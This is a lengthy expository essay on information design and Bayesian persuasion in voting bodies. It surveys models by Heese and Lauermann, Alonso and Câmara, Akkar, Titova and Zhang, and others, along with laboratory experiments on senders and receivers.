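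Bergemann and colleagues judge a rule by the receiver's worst-case regret, the most she could lose by not knowing the sender's preferences and available tests. Some fixed-share rule always minimizes this regret. If she instead takes the best action after each result, as the lone reviewer does, her worst-case regret equals the entire value of full information.

Suppose the lone reviewer commits to approving 30% of proposals. The sender then gets approval 30% of the time whichever test he runs, so he no longer gains from a noisy one. If he also cares about whether she decides correctly, he will run the most accurate test he can, and if that test is perfect, she will approve exactly the beneficial proposals. Bergemann and colleagues assume he does care about this, although his bias towards one action may be much stronger. If he cares only about approval, as the sender in the voting models does,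 he is indifferent between all tests and might run an uninformative one. She would then approve 30% of proposals at random and be right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% if she rejected everything.

She would also have to keep to the 30% limit. If the sender's test passed 33 proposals in 100, each with a 90% chance of being beneficial, she would have to reject three that she would rather approve.

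## Members who have their own information or talk to each other

So far, members have known only what the sender showed them and have not compared results with each other. In real voting bodies, members have their own information, talk before they vote, commission second opinions and hear from people who oppose the proposal.

### What a large group can work out by voting

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each member has a signal, a private piece of information that is right 60% of the time, independently of everyone else's. If all members vote according to their signals, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three members, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101.

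This version of the theorem holds only if signals are strong enough to overcome the prior. With a 30% prior, a favorable signal of this kind raises a member's belief only to 39%. Sincere members with a 50% threshold would therefore vote no regardless of their signals, and a group of any size would reject everything.

In 1997, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved a stronger version for strategic members with different thresholds. Heese and Lauermann (2024) restate it for two states in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*. Members don't know each other's thresholds or signals, and some are partisans, who vote the same way whatever the evidence. The rest would approve a proposal they knew to be beneficial and reject one they knew to be harmful. As the electorate grows, the majority becomes almost certain to vote as it would if everyone knew the state.

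The proof depends on what a member would infer from a tie:

1. Members with favorable signals are more willing to approve, so the yes share is higher when the proposal is beneficial.
2. A tie can't make members nearly certain that the proposal is beneficial. If it did, almost everyone except the partisans would vote yes in both states, and yes would win by a little less when the proposal was harmful. A tie would then point towards harm, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument rules out near-certainty that the proposal is harmful.
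3. In a large electorate, a tie is vastly more likely in whichever state has the closer vote. Members can stay uncertain after a tie only if the vote is equally close in both states, so the yes share must be as far above half for beneficial proposals as it is below half for harmful ones.

For example, if thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and signals are right two thirds of the time, about 56% of a large electorate votes yes on a beneficial proposal and 44% on a harmful one. With several thousand voters, the majority is almost never wrong.

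This defeats most of the sender's methods. A public test only changes the members' starting belief, and the theorem holds for every starting belief except certainty. Sending each member a separate, independent message doesn't help him either. The noisy test that succeeds 60% of the time with a lone reviewer would succeed only about 30% of the time with a large electorate of this kind, even if each voter's own information was poor.

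The theorem doesn't cover members who want opposite outcomes in the same state, like those in Alonso and Câmara's first example. According to Heese and Lauermann, Sourav Bhattacharya showed in 2013 that a large electorate with such conflicts can fail to reach the full-information outcome, even without a sender.

### Evidence that is almost always accurate

The sender can still win by sending private messages that are correlated across members. Heese and Lauermann (2025) report that he can bring about any outcome he likes in some equilibrium of a large election, including the opposite of what the voters would choose if they knew the truth.

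The method also works in small groups. In the December 2024 version, Heese and Lauermann give an example with 11 members, the size of a small jury. The proposal has a one in three chance of being beneficial, and the members have evenly spread thresholds and signals that are right two thirds of the time. A sender who always wants approval announces the following design:

| Case | How often | What the members receive |
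|---|---|---|
| Beneficial, usual case | 31.1% | All receive "beneficial" |
| Harmful, usual case | 62.2% | All receive "harmful" |
| Beneficial, rare case | 2.2% | Each receives a blank, or, one time in 225, "harmful" |
| Harmful, rare case | 4.4% | All receive a blank |

The messages reveal the state to everyone 93% of the time. A message is wrong only when a member receives the message "harmful" about a beneficial proposal, and the announced design includes this error. The sender therefore meets the standard of faithful reporting.

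A member who receives the message "beneficial" knows it is true and votes yes. Members who receive blanks have little information beyond their own signals, so they split fairly evenly, as the jury theorem predicts.

A member who receives "harmful" should vote yes if at least 99% of members who receive that message vote yes. On the message alone, the odds are 6,300 to 1 that the proposal is harmful, but her vote matters only if the other ten split five to five. In the usual case, all ten have also received "harmful" and will almost never split evenly. In the rare case, they almost certainly hold blanks, and an even split is quite likely. An even split is at least 19⁵ (about 2.5 million) times as likely in the rare case as in the usual one. Given a tie, the odds are therefore at least 2.5 million to 6,300, or about 390 to 1, that the proposal is beneficial. If her own signal is unfavorable,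 they are still almost 200 to 1.

She therefore votes yes unless her threshold is above 99%, which matches the assumption about how the others vote. The committee approves more than 93% of proposals and decides correctly on little more than a third. With only their own signals, the same 11 members would approve about 27% and decide correctly on about 69%.

The sender doesn't need the members to start out voting yes. If each member expected the others to believe "harmful" and vote no, she would expect a landslide against the proposal, so a tie would again suggest that the others held blanks. Her best reply would still be to vote yes.

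An earlier version of the paper, Heese and Lauermann (2021), has a simpler example in which 15 members have no information of their own. Out of 1,050 proposals, 350 are beneficial. On 250 of these and 600 of the harmful ones, every member receives the same message. On the remaining 200, half of them beneficial, members receive blanks, except that if the proposal is beneficial, each member has a one in 49 chance of receiving the common message instead. A member who receives the common message thinks there is about a 30% chance that the proposal is beneficial. But her vote matters only if the others tie, and then they probably hold blanks, which would mean that the proposal is beneficial. She therefore votes yes, and the committee approves more than 80% of proposals, compared with about 9% without evidence.

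This is close to the 99.3% design for the committee of three, in which the sender usually recommended approval without looking. That sender had to produce exactly two yes votes in the rare case, so he needed to know how each member would vote. Heese and Lauermann's sender doesn't need to know the members' thresholds or signals, because members who hold blanks produce the close vote themselves. He doesn't need to know the quota either, since the same design works under a supermajority rule, provided the partisans alone can't settle the vote. A higher quota forced the sender to give better evidence in Alonso and Câmara's model, but it doesn't protect a large electorate here.

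Abstention doesn't reliably protect the voters either. Heese and Lauermann find that if voting is costly and few voters are partisans, the sender can still reverse the outcome. Voters who get blank messages abstain for fear of tipping the vote the wrong way, and the others vote against their messages. The sender doesn't need to know the state. If the voters' signals take two values and are equally accurate in both states, he only needs information as good as two voters' signals combined.

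### The other equilibrium

The same messages also allow an equilibrium that gives the full-information outcome. If all the voters have the same threshold, they could ignore the sender and rely on their own signals, which would almost always give the right result in a large electorate. The best strategy for the group must do at least as well, and it is always an equilibrium when everyone wants the same thing. Heese and Lauermann prove that such an equilibrium exists even if thresholds differ.

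With thresholds and signals like those of the 11 members, however, this equilibrium requires about 44% of a large electorate to vote yes even after everyone has received "harmful". If the vote were any less close, voters would take a tie to mean that the others held blanks, and they would switch to yes. If it were closer, they would take a tie as confirmation of the harm, and nearly all would vote no, making the vote less close. Heese and Lauermann point out that voters would need to know the distribution of thresholds to find this balance. In the manipulated equilibrium, they need only interpret their message as if it came from the rare case. That equilibrium is also more robust, because voters' best replies stay much the same if others deviate slightly.

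Still, it seems unlikely that many people would override 6,300-to-1 evidence because of a tie that almost never happens. The sender can still win if some voters don't. In another of Heese and Lauermann's examples, 40% of 199 voters are sincere, and the sender wins more than 99% of the time. He sends the common message instead of "harmful", so the sincere voters see nothing alarming.

Better information among voters can even help a sender who disguises his messages as that information. Denter and Ginzburg (2026), in *Troll Farms*, model a government that replaces some of the voters' genuine signals with uninformative imitations. Because voters can't tell them apart, a more accurate genuine signal also makes the imitations more persuasive. When the government uses its best strategy, greater accuracy raises its vote share whether or not it is competent. This strategy is disinformation and would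 break a rule against false statements if the fake accounts claimed to be real people, whereas Heese and Lauermann's sender announces exactly what he is doing.

### Comparing messages before the vote

Members who pool everything they received all have the same evidence, so the private design becomes a public one. The sender's private designs do badly when this happens, because he relied on each member not knowing what the others had seen:

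| Private design | Approved if members don't share | Approved if they pool |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent tests | 57.6% | 35.5% |
| An honest and a partisan economist | 75% | 30% |
| Five members, one pass more than the quota | 67.5% | 30% |
| Lenient, middle and strict members (50% prior) | 70% | 20% |
| Recommending approval to all without looking | 99.3% | 0.3% |

In the second row, for example, a beneficial proposal always gets three passes and a harmful one gets two or none, so members who share their results can tell which it is by counting the passes. Heese and Lauermann likewise note that the messages in their scheme must stay private, since together they would nearly always reveal the state.

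A sender who expects the members to pool their evidence will use his best public evidence instead. In the example with three identical members, this wins 60% of the time. Pooling therefore removes only the extra power of private evidence. It doesn't help the members of Alonso and Câmara's committees, because the evidence that harms them is public.

Communication can limit the sender even if only some members talk. Suppose that in the committee of three, only A and B compare messages. They have the same threshold and now the same information, so they vote alike, and their two votes meet the quota. The sender has to persuade them as he would a lone reviewer and can win at most 60% of the time. In a committee of five with a quota of three, two separate pairs who talk reduce his chances only slightly. Each pair votes as a bloc, so he needs either both pairs or one pair and the fifth member. If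 the members are sincere, he wins 75% of the time, compared with 80% if nobody talks. If three of the five pool their messages, he can win at most 60% of the time.

Members with different thresholds may not want to share their information. In the committee of lenient, middle and strict members, the prior is 50%, so 150 of 300 proposals are beneficial. The lenient and middle members both receive "approve" on 140 of the 300, of which 90 (64%) are beneficial. The lenient member, who needs 60%, gains on average when these pass, but the middle member, who needs 75%, would reject them if she knew who else had received "approve". So the lenient member would prefer that they not compare messages. Heese and Lauermann make a similar point about small committees, where members talk more easily but choose what to reveal based on how it might change the others' votes.

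In larger groups, people usually hear only from those they know. Zhang (2024), in *Persuasion in Networks*, reports that Kerman and Tenev (2021) studied voters who can see their neighbors' messages and worked out the sender's best design for a few simple networks. Zhang's own model, which has no vote, includes believers, who would do what the sender wants without evidence, and sceptics, who would not. The sender gives his message to a few people, and those it persuades pass it on.

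The sender would like test results to reach the sceptics but not the believers, whom a bad result might dissuade. He can't arrange this if both groups are equally well connected, and Zhang finds that a sender who cares only about the average number of people he persuades then does no better through the network than with a public announcement. The network can help him if the sceptics are considerably better connected. It can also help if he dislikes risk, because a public result persuades either all the sceptics or none of them.

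### Members who can investigate

A member who doubts the sender's evidence may be able to pay for her own. Suppose the lone reviewer approves when her belief is at least 50%, but considers it worth investigating whenever her belief is between 20% and 80%. Her investigation always moves her belief to either 20%, where she rejects, or 80%, where she approves.

After a pass on the sender's usual test, she is only 50% sure that the proposal is good. She would then investigate and become 80% sure only half the time, so his approval rate would fall from 60% to 30%. He does better with a test that makes her 80% sure after a pass. He then gets approval 30/80 = 37.5% of the time, and she decides correctly on 92.5 proposals in 100 instead of 70. She never investigates, because the sender's test already gives her enough evidence.

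How much this helps her depends on the cost of investigating. If investigating is worthwhile only when her belief is between 45% and 55%, the sender needs to bring her belief to just 55%, and she decides correctly on about 75 proposals in 100.

*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) extends this argument to a committee whose members all want good policies to pass and bad ones to fail, but differ in how sure they need to be before approving one. A lobbyist provides public evidence, each member may then investigate privately at her own expense, and they vote. Akkar finds that no voting rule does better than letting the most demanding member decide alone. Under any other rule, the committee is at least as likely to block a good policy and to pass a bad one, and every member spends at least as much on investigating.

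The most demanding member is the one who must be most confident before she will approve without investigating further. She isn't necessarily the member with the strictest preferences. Suppose one member would approve at 60% confidence if she couldn't investigate, and another at 90%. If only the first can investigate, and can do so easily, she might keep looking until she is 95% sure, while the second would approve at 90%.

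The proof starts with evidence that satisfies the most demanding member. This evidence also satisfies everyone else, and nobody investigates under any rule, because a member whose vote might not count has even less reason to investigate than one who decides alone. The lobbyist can therefore win at least as often under any other rule as he does against the most demanding member. She already approves every good policy, so any additional approvals must be of bad policies.

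This differs from some earlier advice. Akkar notes that in Nicola Persico's 2004 model, where members gather information and there is no lobbyist, high quotas are often a mistake because they weaken each member's reason to investigate. Alonso and Câmara, whose members can't investigate, favor unanimity when the members' interests are sufficiently aligned. A single demanding decision-maker avoids both problems. Designs like Heese and Lauermann's also don't work on her, because her vote always decides, so she learns nothing from imagining a tie.

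Akkar's result assumes that the members play the equilibrium the lobbyist likes best, and he acknowledges that this matters for the proof. It also assumes that everyone knows who the most demanding member is, and that the members agree on which policies are good. If one of them gained from policies that hurt the rest, giving her sole control would be a poor way to protect the others.

### A second sender who wants the opposite

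An opponent of the proposal may investigate for the members. Suppose he wants the lone reviewer to reject and can run any public test he likes after seeing the first sender's result. If she thinks the proposal is 50% likely to be beneficial, he can run a test that confirms a few beneficial proposals and leaves her just under 50% about the rest, so she rejects nearly everything. If her belief $\mu$ is above 50%, he can cut the chance of approval to about $2\mu - 1$, and if it is below 50%, she rejects anyway.

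The first sender now gains nothing from partial evidence. A result that leaves the reviewer 80% sure the proposal is beneficial leads to approval only 60% of the time, and one that leaves her 50% sure almost never does. The chance of approval is always lower than her belief that the proposal is beneficial, unless that belief is 0% or 100%. Her beliefs average 30% across the possible results, so he can get approval at most 30% of the time, and he reaches this limit only with the perfect test.

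The order doesn't matter. If the first sender goes last, he can raise the chance of approval to $2\mu$ for any belief below 50%. The chance of approval is then always higher than the reviewer's belief, again unless she is certain. The opponent can do no better than the perfect test, and the reviewer learns the truth either way.

Opposition also helps the members in Alonso and Câmara's first example, where each state has one winner and two losers. After the sender announces "not c", an opponent can reveal the true state, and the two losers then vote no. The proposal never passes, so each member gets 0 instead of losing 0.3 on average.

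An opponent of the proposal can do as much damage as the original sender if no one answers him. If all the gains and losses in that example are reversed, the proposal hurts one member by 1.1 and helps the other two by 1 each in each state. Without evidence, all three would approve and gain 0.3 on average, and with full evidence two of them would approve in every state. But if the opponent announces "not c", A and B each expect to lose 0.05 and vote no, and he can defeat the proposal with an announcement of this kind whatever the state.

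Two senders who both want approval don't protect the members, because neither has a reason to correct the other. An opponent with poor tests protects the members only partly, and how much depends on whether he can choose when to use the tests. Suppose his only test passes every beneficial proposal and half of the harmful ones. If he can run it after seeing the first sender's result, the first sender's approval rate falls from 60% to 45%. If the rules instead require this test for every proposal, the first sender can take it into account. He designs his own test to pass 6/7 of the harmful proposals instead of 3/7, the required test removes half of those, and his approval rate returns to 60%.

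## Whether the sender must be bound to a procedure

Almost every result so far depends on the sender's commitment to a procedure, which he would often like to break. Suppose he runs the noisy test for the lone reviewer, but only he sees the result. After a fail, an honest report would get the proposal rejected, so he reports a pass. The reviewer knows he would report a pass either way, so she learns nothing and rejects. His approval rate falls from 60% to zero, and even the 30 beneficial proposals in every 100 are rejected.

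### The test and the report

In this example, the sender is committed to the test, since the reviewer knows which one he ran, but not to reporting its result. Now suppose that he can't misstate a result, but nobody can see which test produced it. He runs a test that passes everything and truthfully reports a pass, and the reviewer again learns nothing. With one reviewer and two states, the sender needs both commitments.

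*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* further divides the commitment to reporting, because a sender who can't forge a result may still be able to hide it.

The sender would welcome a rule against false reports, because he cannot otherwise commit to reporting truthfully. If his test is public, the rule raises his approval rate from zero to 60%, while the reviewer decides correctly on 70% of proposals with or without it.

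### True statements that he can prove

Titova and Zhang study a sender who makes no promises but can say only what is provably true. They show that he does as well as a committed sender exactly when some best outcome under commitment is both deterministic and incentive-compatible. An outcome is deterministic if the decision-maker always does the same thing in a given state. Incentive-compatible here means that the sender does at least as well in every state as he would by revealing it.

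The 60% outcome isn't deterministic, because the reviewer approves only 3/7 of the harmful proposals. A sender who knows that a proposal is harmful but has a true statement that would win approval will always use it. Incentive compatibility is not a problem when the only choices are to approve or reject, because there is always an optimal design under commitment that passes every beneficial proposal.

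The sender can get around the problem if he can distinguish many kinds of harmful proposal, as in the earlier example with a hundred kinds. Titova and Zhang add that he can also use labels that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose proposals arrive equally often on each day of the week, and the reviewer doesn't see the day. The sender proves that the proposal is beneficial or arrived on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, without showing which part is true. This statement holds for all the beneficial proposals and 3/7 of the harmful ones, so the reviewer's posterior is 50% and she approves. If a harmful proposal arrived on a Thursday, he can't make the statement because it would be false. He again wins 60% of the time.

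However, as in the two-state case, the reviewer can now defend herself by taking any vague statement as a sign of harm, which leaves the sender with 30%. Her suspicion is consistent with what he then does, so neither has a reason to change. She can't do this to a committed sender, because the announced design fixes what a pass means.

### A majority that needs no commitment

In Alonso and Câmara's first example, where each of three states has one winner and two losers, the sender needs neither labels nor commitment. When he knows that the state is a, he tosses a coin and announces either "a or b" or "a or c", and he does the equivalent in the other states. This gives the members the same evidence as the committed sender's test, so two of them always vote yes. Every announcement is true and checkable. The proposal passes in every state, so he never gains by announcing something else. Each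 member still loses 0.3 on average.

Members don't have to be able to check the announcements. The sender gains nothing by lying, because true and false announcements would both win two votes.

The sender depends on the members expecting a fair coin. If he says "a or b" half the time in state b, he must say it between about 45% and 55% of the time in state a, or he loses one of the two votes. Nothing forces him to do this, but he has no reason not to. The proposal would also fail if the members were all suspicious and took "a or b" to mean a, because only A would then vote yes.

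The same method works in the four-state example, where the sender can truthfully say that the proposal is "sound or has the flaw that mainly hurts C" and win the votes of A and B. All three members again lose on average.

The sender does worse without commitment when the committee judges good, mediocre and bad proposals. With commitment, he got 375 of every 1,000 proposals passed, including 75 of the 700 bad ones. Without it, if a true statement won approval for some bad proposals, he would make it about all of them, and it would no longer persuade the members. The best he can do is prove that a proposal is "good or mediocre" whenever it is. All three members then vote yes, and 30% of proposals pass. On average, A gains 0.15 instead of losing 0.30 under commitment, B gains 0.05 instead of losing 0.10, and C gains 0.16 instead of 0.085.

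This protection disappears if the sender can draw finer distinctions among bad proposals. Suppose they come in 28 recognizable kinds, each accounting for 25 proposals in 1,000. He picks three kinds and announces "good, or one of these three kinds" for all proposals of those kinds and for three quarters of the good ones. He announces "good or mediocre" for the mediocre proposals and the remaining good ones. Each announcement covers the same mixture of proposals as under commitment, so 37.5% of proposals pass and A loses 0.30 again.

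### Different truths for opposed voters

A sender without commitment can also send different truthful messages to different voters. In an earlier version of Titova and Zhang's paper, which Titova wrote alone in 2021, a political challenger needs the votes of two voters, L and R. L's ideal policy is to the left of the status quo and R's is to the right, and each votes for whichever policy she expects to be closer to her ideal. Both also lean slightly towards the status quo. If they share a belief about the challenger's policy, at most one of them votes for him, so he can't win with public statements.

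Suppose the status quo is 0.5, the voters' ideals are 0.3 and 0.7, and all policies are equally likely. Ignoring the slight bias, the challenger can prove to L that his policy is between 0.10 and 0.78, and to R that it is between 0.22 and 0.90. Each range includes enough policies that the voter likes to make up for those she dislikes. He can truthfully make both statements if his policy is between 0.22 and 0.78, so he wins about 57% of the time. Titova finds that polarization helps him. In this example, if R's ideal moves to 0.8, his chance of winning rises to about 69%.

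Titova assumes the voters are sincere, and the example depends on this assumption. L's vote matters only if R votes yes, which implies that the policy is between 0.22 and 0.78. A strategic L would expect a small loss from such a policy and vote no.

### A sender who is bound only some of the time

In a 2022 model that Lipnowski and colleagues later extended, the sender announces a design, but there is some probability that he can secretly replace the result. Let $\chi$ be the probability that he is bound, meaning that he can't do this. When he is free, he always reports a pass. If the announced test passes a share $h$ of harmful proposals, the lone reviewer approves after a pass only if

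$$(1-\chi) + \chi h \le \tfrac{3}{7}$$

The left side is the share of harmful proposals that get a pass, either from the test or from a false report. If the sender is bound 80% of the time, he announces a test that passes 2/7 of the harmful proposals, and his false reports raise the total to 3/7. He still wins 60% of the time. He can win this often as long as he is bound at least 4/7 of the time (about 57%). Below that, even a perfect test can't make a pass convincing, and he never wins.

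A large group requires much less. In Heese and Lauermann's example with 15 members, the sender usually sends everyone the same message but needs occasional blanks to make a tie look like good news. A sender who is free to choose sends the common message every time, because it wins more votes than a blank. He therefore has to be bound only often enough to produce the blanks, which he needs on 2/7 of beneficial proposals. In a group of $2n+1$ members, the requirement falls to $2/n$:

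| Who decides | How often the sender must be bound | Approval rate he keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Lone reviewer | 57% | 60% |
| 15 members | 29% | Over 80% |
| 101 members | 4% | Over 80% |
| 1,001 members | 0.4% | Over 80% |

Heese and Lauermann conclude that a sender who faces a large electorate needs almost no commitment. With a committee of 15, the sender still needs substantial commitment.

### A public test with reports that nobody can check

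A committee chair often controls both the investigation and the report of its findings. The members may know which referees he consulted but have only his word for what the referees said. Du, Li and Xu (2026) study this case in *Going Public*. Their sender publicly chooses a test, sees the result alone, and decides whether to propose the project. Proposing slightly lowers his payoff. If he proposes, he sends messages that the members can't verify, and they vote. He can lose from a bad project, so the members learn something when he proposes one.

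Du and colleagues find that public messages do at least as well for the sender as private ones. In *Pivotal persuasion*, by contrast, the sender is fully committed and prefers private messages. Every member sometimes votes by mistake in Du and colleagues' model, so an extra yes vote always improves the sender's chances. Without full commitment, once he has decided to propose, he therefore sends each member whichever private message is most likely to win her vote, regardless of the test result. The members know this, so they learn only that he made a proposal.

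Without commitment, the sender could not use the 99.3% design, which depended on sometimes recommending a beneficial proposal to only two of the three members. He would recommend it to the third member as well, in case one of the others mistakenly voted no. A recommendation would then be worthless, and all three would vote no.

Public messages can still be credible if they all give the sender the same chance of approval. In the three-state example, each announcement wins exactly two votes, so he has no reason to misreport. But if A and B were even slightly more likely than C to turn up and vote, he would prefer to announce "not c" every time, and the members would stop believing him.

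Public messages do strictly better than private ones only if two members are what Du and colleagues call conflicting allies. Each shares some of the sender's interests, but no belief would lead both of them to vote yes. Their example is a trade bill that needs one yes vote to pass and may help producers at the expense of consumers. The benefit to producers, $\theta$, is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If the bill passes, the sender gains $\theta$, a pro-producer member gains $\theta - 0.6$, and a pro-consumer member gains $0.3 - \theta$.

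With private messages, the members learn only that the sender has proposed the bill. If he proposes it whenever $\theta$ is positive, they expect $\theta$ to be 0.5, which is too high for the pro-consumer member and too low for the pro-producer one, so both vote no. He has to propose only bills with $\theta$ above 0.2, which raises the average to 0.6 and wins the pro-producer member's vote. The bill then passes 40% of the time.

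With public messages, the sender can use a test that shows whether $\theta$ is negative, between 0 and 0.2, or higher. The pro-consumer member votes for the bill in the middle range, and the pro-producer member votes for it in the top range. Each report wins one vote, so he can be believed, and the bill passes 50% of the time. With private messages, he would have told each member whatever would win her vote. The two members lose 0.10 and 0.05 on average, so public evidence can harm a majority even when the sender isn't bound to report it truthfully.

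### Tests that the sender can hide

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public test but may run others in secret and show only the favorable results. Its main example is drug companies. Of 4,209 trials whose sponsors owed results to the American drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, only about 41% met the one-year deadline.

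If the reviewer knows how many extra tests the sender can run, secrecy doesn't hurt him. He can run that many uninformative tests and show her all the results, which proves that he is hiding nothing. If she doesn't know, the outcome depends on whether he could gain from further good news after the public result. In the approval example he couldn't, because after a pass she already approves, and after a fail she is certain that the proposal is harmful, so the 60% outcome still holds.

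The sender may not get his full-commitment payoff if the receiver has intermediate options. Suppose she rejects when her belief that the proposal is good is below 1/3, approves a pilot when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and approves in full above that. Rejection, a pilot and full approval are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. With a 30% prior, his best public test leaves her belief at either 0 or 1/3, and at 1/3 she approves a pilot. He would then want to run a perfect test in secret and reveal the result only if it was good. If she suspects this, his silence lowers her belief below 1/3 and she rejects. Dai and colleagues show that in cases like this, if she is uncertain enough about his capacity for testing, no equilibrium gives him his full-commitment payoff.

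In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, a sender whose tests are all secret gets the same outcome as one bound to a procedure by using a stricter test. Suppose he can always run one test, and after each test there is a 50% chance that he can run another. He chooses a test that passes 3/11 of harmful proposals, instead of the 3/7 he would choose under commitment, repeats it as often as he can, and shows a pass if he gets one. If the reviewer thought he had run only one test, a pass would make her 61% sure that the proposal is beneficial. She knows that he may have tried several times, so she is only 50% sure, and she approves. With repetition, 3/7 of the harmful proposals get through, and he wins approval 60% of the time.

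This requires that he can always run at least one test. If there is a 5% chance that he can't, the reviewer must still reject when he shows her nothing, because otherwise he would hide every failing result. Some beneficial proposals are then rejected because he couldn't test them, and he can win at most 57% of the time.

### Dealing with the same people again

A sender who expects to bring more proposals may report faithfully to protect his reputation. Suppose the lone reviewer learns the true test result after each decision and never believes him again if he has lied. By falsely reporting a pass, he gains one approval but loses approval on 60% of later proposals. Lying benefits him only if he values each proposal at less than 62.5% of the one before it.

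Reputation works less well if she learns only whether the approved proposals turned out to be harmful. Half of them will be harmful even if he reports faithfully, so a single bad approval doesn't prove he misreported. If he always reported a pass and she approved, 70% would be harmful, and she would need a long record to tell this apart from faithful reporting. Any rule that punished him for a run of bad approvals would sometimes punish him for bad luck. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* cites work by Best and Quigley and by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti in which reputation gives the sender the payoff he would get with commitment, at least approximately and under some conditions.

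The reviewer may find it easier to monitor how often the sender reports a pass. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender who can misreport individual results as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same. For a sender who cares only about getting approvals, this constraint is as good as full commitment. If exactly 60 proposals in 100 must pass, he gains nothing by changing which ones pass. But if he earns a little more from harmful approvals, he will pass harmful proposals in place of beneficial ones, and the reviewer will stop trusting a pass. The paper gives an example in which a sender who would gain from persuasion under full commitment gains nothing once he can make such swaps.

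## What experiments with people and language models show

The theory assumes that a sender can find the test that leaves a reviewer just willing to approve, and that the reviewer can work out how much evidence a pass provides. Some private designs also require members to reason about votes they can't see. Economists have tested senders and receivers in the laboratory, usually in pairs, and have also tested how voters reason in committees without a sender.

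### Guessing the color of a ball

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University to play a version of the approval example. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue balls. The receiver guesses the color and earns $2 if she is right. The sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. A red ball corresponds to a beneficial proposal, with a prior probability of one in three, and the receiver should guess red when she thinks red is at least 50% likely.

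The sender uses sliders to fix how often he will send each message for each ball color, and the receiver sees the settings. The sender does best by saying "red" about every red ball and half of the blue ones. A Bayesian receiver then guesses red two thirds of the time.

In half the experiment's sessions the sender could send any message, and in the other half he could only tell the truth or stay silent. To vary his commitment, the experiment let him secretly revise his settings after seeing the ball, but the computer used the original settings 20%, 80% or 100% of the time. Each person played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten, when people had some experience. *Econometrica* published a later version of the paper in 2022.

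Fréchette and colleagues measure how much a sender reveals by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess that a Bayesian receiver would make. It is 0 if his messages are useless to her and 1 if she always guesses correctly. A fully committed sender's best strategy gives a correlation of 0.5, whether or not he may lie. If he may not lie, he says "blue" for half of the blue balls and stays silent about all the others, so that she guesses red when he is silent.

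| How often the sender is bound | Any message: predicted | Any message: observed | Truth or silence: predicted | Truth or silence: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment led senders who could lie to reveal more and senders who could not lie to reveal less, as the theory predicts. People also understood why commitment mattered. In the sessions with 80% commitment and no ban on lying, the correlation between the senders' announced settings and the ball was 0.43. It fell to 0.02 once they saw the ball and could revise.

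The bottom row departs most from the theory, which predicts that fully committed senders reveal equally much under both rules. Those who could not lie revealed far more. Fréchette and colleagues attribute this to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behave as if they had no commitment. If such senders may lie, they say "red" about every ball and the receiver learns nothing. If they may not, they announce every red ball, which reveals the color of all the balls. With 80% commitment, about 30% of choices fitted this pattern when lying was possible and 33% when it was not. A model with these types of sender and some random error reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap between the two rules. Dislike of lying can't explain the gap, because it would have made senders who could lie reveal more.

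A ban on false statements helped receivers more than predicted, and Fréchette and colleagues see this as a new reason to make misreporting difficult. But receivers gained the extra benefit because senders failed to use silence to their advantage. In the sessions with 80% commitment and a ban on lying, 23% of choices already came close to the best strategy in theory. A professional lobbyist, or anyone with time to work out the problem, would probably learn that strategy too.

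Senders also do better when the task is simpler. Fréchette and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Nguyen in which senders chose from a short menu of ready-made tests. Many picked the test that worked best given how receivers behaved, which revealed only part of the truth. In a 2019 experiment by Aristidou and colleagues, which built part of the theory's solution into the task, senders came close to the predicted strategy on average. They also gained more by controlling information than by offering money.

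### How receivers interpret a message

Receivers respond to evidence, but not as exactly as the theory assumes. Fréchette and colleagues ran a simpler version of the game with 70 more people, in which senders had full commitment and could send only the messages "red" and "blue". Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when a message made red at least 50% likely, and 11% of the time otherwise. A Bayesian would have guessed red always in the first case and never in the second.

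The wording also affected their guesses. When the evidence favored red, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% if it was "blue", although the probabilities already accounted for the wording.

Almost nine in ten receivers made at least 80% of their guesses as if they had a fixed threshold, but the thresholds varied. Some people demanded more evidence than they needed, and others demanded too little. Only about a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of a Bayesian's.

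A sender who faces such people should reveal more than the theory recommends, because an even chance of red persuades only some of them. In the main experiment, the best response to a typical receiver had a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. This means saying "red" for about 37% of the blue balls instead of half, which leaves a Bayesian receiver 57% sure that the ball is red. Partial disclosure still earned the sender more than revealing everything or nothing.

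Receivers also took into account how often the sender could revise his announced settings. When those settings implied that red was more likely than not, receivers were about 40 percentage points more likely to guess red if the sender was always bound by them than if he was bound only 20% of the time.

In another version, with 72 people, the payoffs raised the receiver's threshold to 75%. The theory predicts that senders will respond with more informative evidence, which is why a higher quota can help a committee. Senders did respond this way, but much less than predicted. The variance of the receiver's posteriors, which is larger when the evidence is more informative, rose from 0.067 to 0.094, while the theory predicted a rise from 0.055 to 0.14. Some senders used a test that would have convinced a receiver with a 50% threshold but not one with a 75% threshold. The higher threshold therefore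 partly protected the receiver, but it also led some senders to lose cases they could have won.

### Whether voters ask when their vote decides

All of these games had a single receiver. The evidence on whether members of a group consider when their votes are pivotal is mixed.

In 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published an experiment on mock juries in which each juror had a private signal about the defendant's guilt. If conviction has to be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict, which suggests that they had signs of guilt. She should therefore sometimes vote to convict even if her own signal points to innocence. Jurors whose signals pointed to innocence voted to convict more than a third of the time in juries of three and nearly half the time in juries of six. The theory predicted about a third and two thirds. Under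 majority rule, where the same reasoning gives jurors no reason to vote against their signals, they rarely did.

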